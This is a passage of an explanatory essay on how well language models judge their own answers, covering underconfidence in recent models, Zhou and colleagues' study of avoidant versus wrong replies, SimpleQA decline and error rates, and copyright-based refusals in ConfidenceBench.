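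Recent models were underconfident in another test, on tasks they mostly solve. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) compares stated confidence with accuracy on a web search benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku were overconfident, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were underconfident. GPT-5.4 stated 25% confidence on questions where it was right 75% of the time. Developers may have overcorrected for earlier overconfidence, according to the essay. If so, the correction would help only on questions that GPT-5.4 usually gets wrong.

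### Models that answer instead of declining

Before developers published many confidence figures, researchers often studied whether models declined to answer. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. They classified replies as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant replies were refusals, statements such as "I don't know" and off-topic answers.

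Early models often avoided questions. Larger and post-trained models avoided far fewer and gave more correct answers, but also many more plausible-looking wrong ones. They still made mistakes even on questions that people considered easy. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. They caught errors reliably only where checking is simple, as with easy additions and anagrams.

A model can be calibrated without declining any questions, and declining half of them does not prevent it from being badly overconfident on the rest. Declining works like a confidence threshold and is useful only if the model declines mainly the questions it would have got wrong.

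The early models' avoidance did little to warn users about hard questions, because Zhou and colleagues found that it hardly increased with difficulty. Many avoidant replies probably came from models that had not learned to respond to a request, so losing that behaviour doesn't mean losing self-knowledge. The study also compares models that differ in size, data and post-training all at once, and the newest of them was GPT-4. It is good evidence that users of those models met more plausible errors, but weak evidence that size made the models worse at judging their own answers.

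SimpleQA has since provided a cleaner example. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, declined 75.3% of the questions and got 19.6% wrong. Claude 3 Opus, the largest, declined 39.6% and got 36.9% wrong. Opus gave nearly twice as many wrong answers, as Zhou and colleagues would predict, but when it did answer, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 21% for Haiku. The better choice depends on whether the aim is to minimize the total number of wrong answers or to be able to rely on the answers given.

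Developers can reverse the trend towards answering everything. In September 2025, OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its smaller reasoning models. The older one, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. It made nearly two-thirds fewer errors than o4-mini, with accuracy only two percentage points lower, so it was mostly declining questions that it would have got wrong.

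Other recent models nearly always answer but lower their stated confidence. In ConfidenceBench, the Claude and Gemini 3.1 models almost never refused. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, on 18.7% of questions. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues explain that most refusals came on the questions about words in books, where models usually cited copyright. A refusal on copyright grounds doesn't show whether the model knew the answer.
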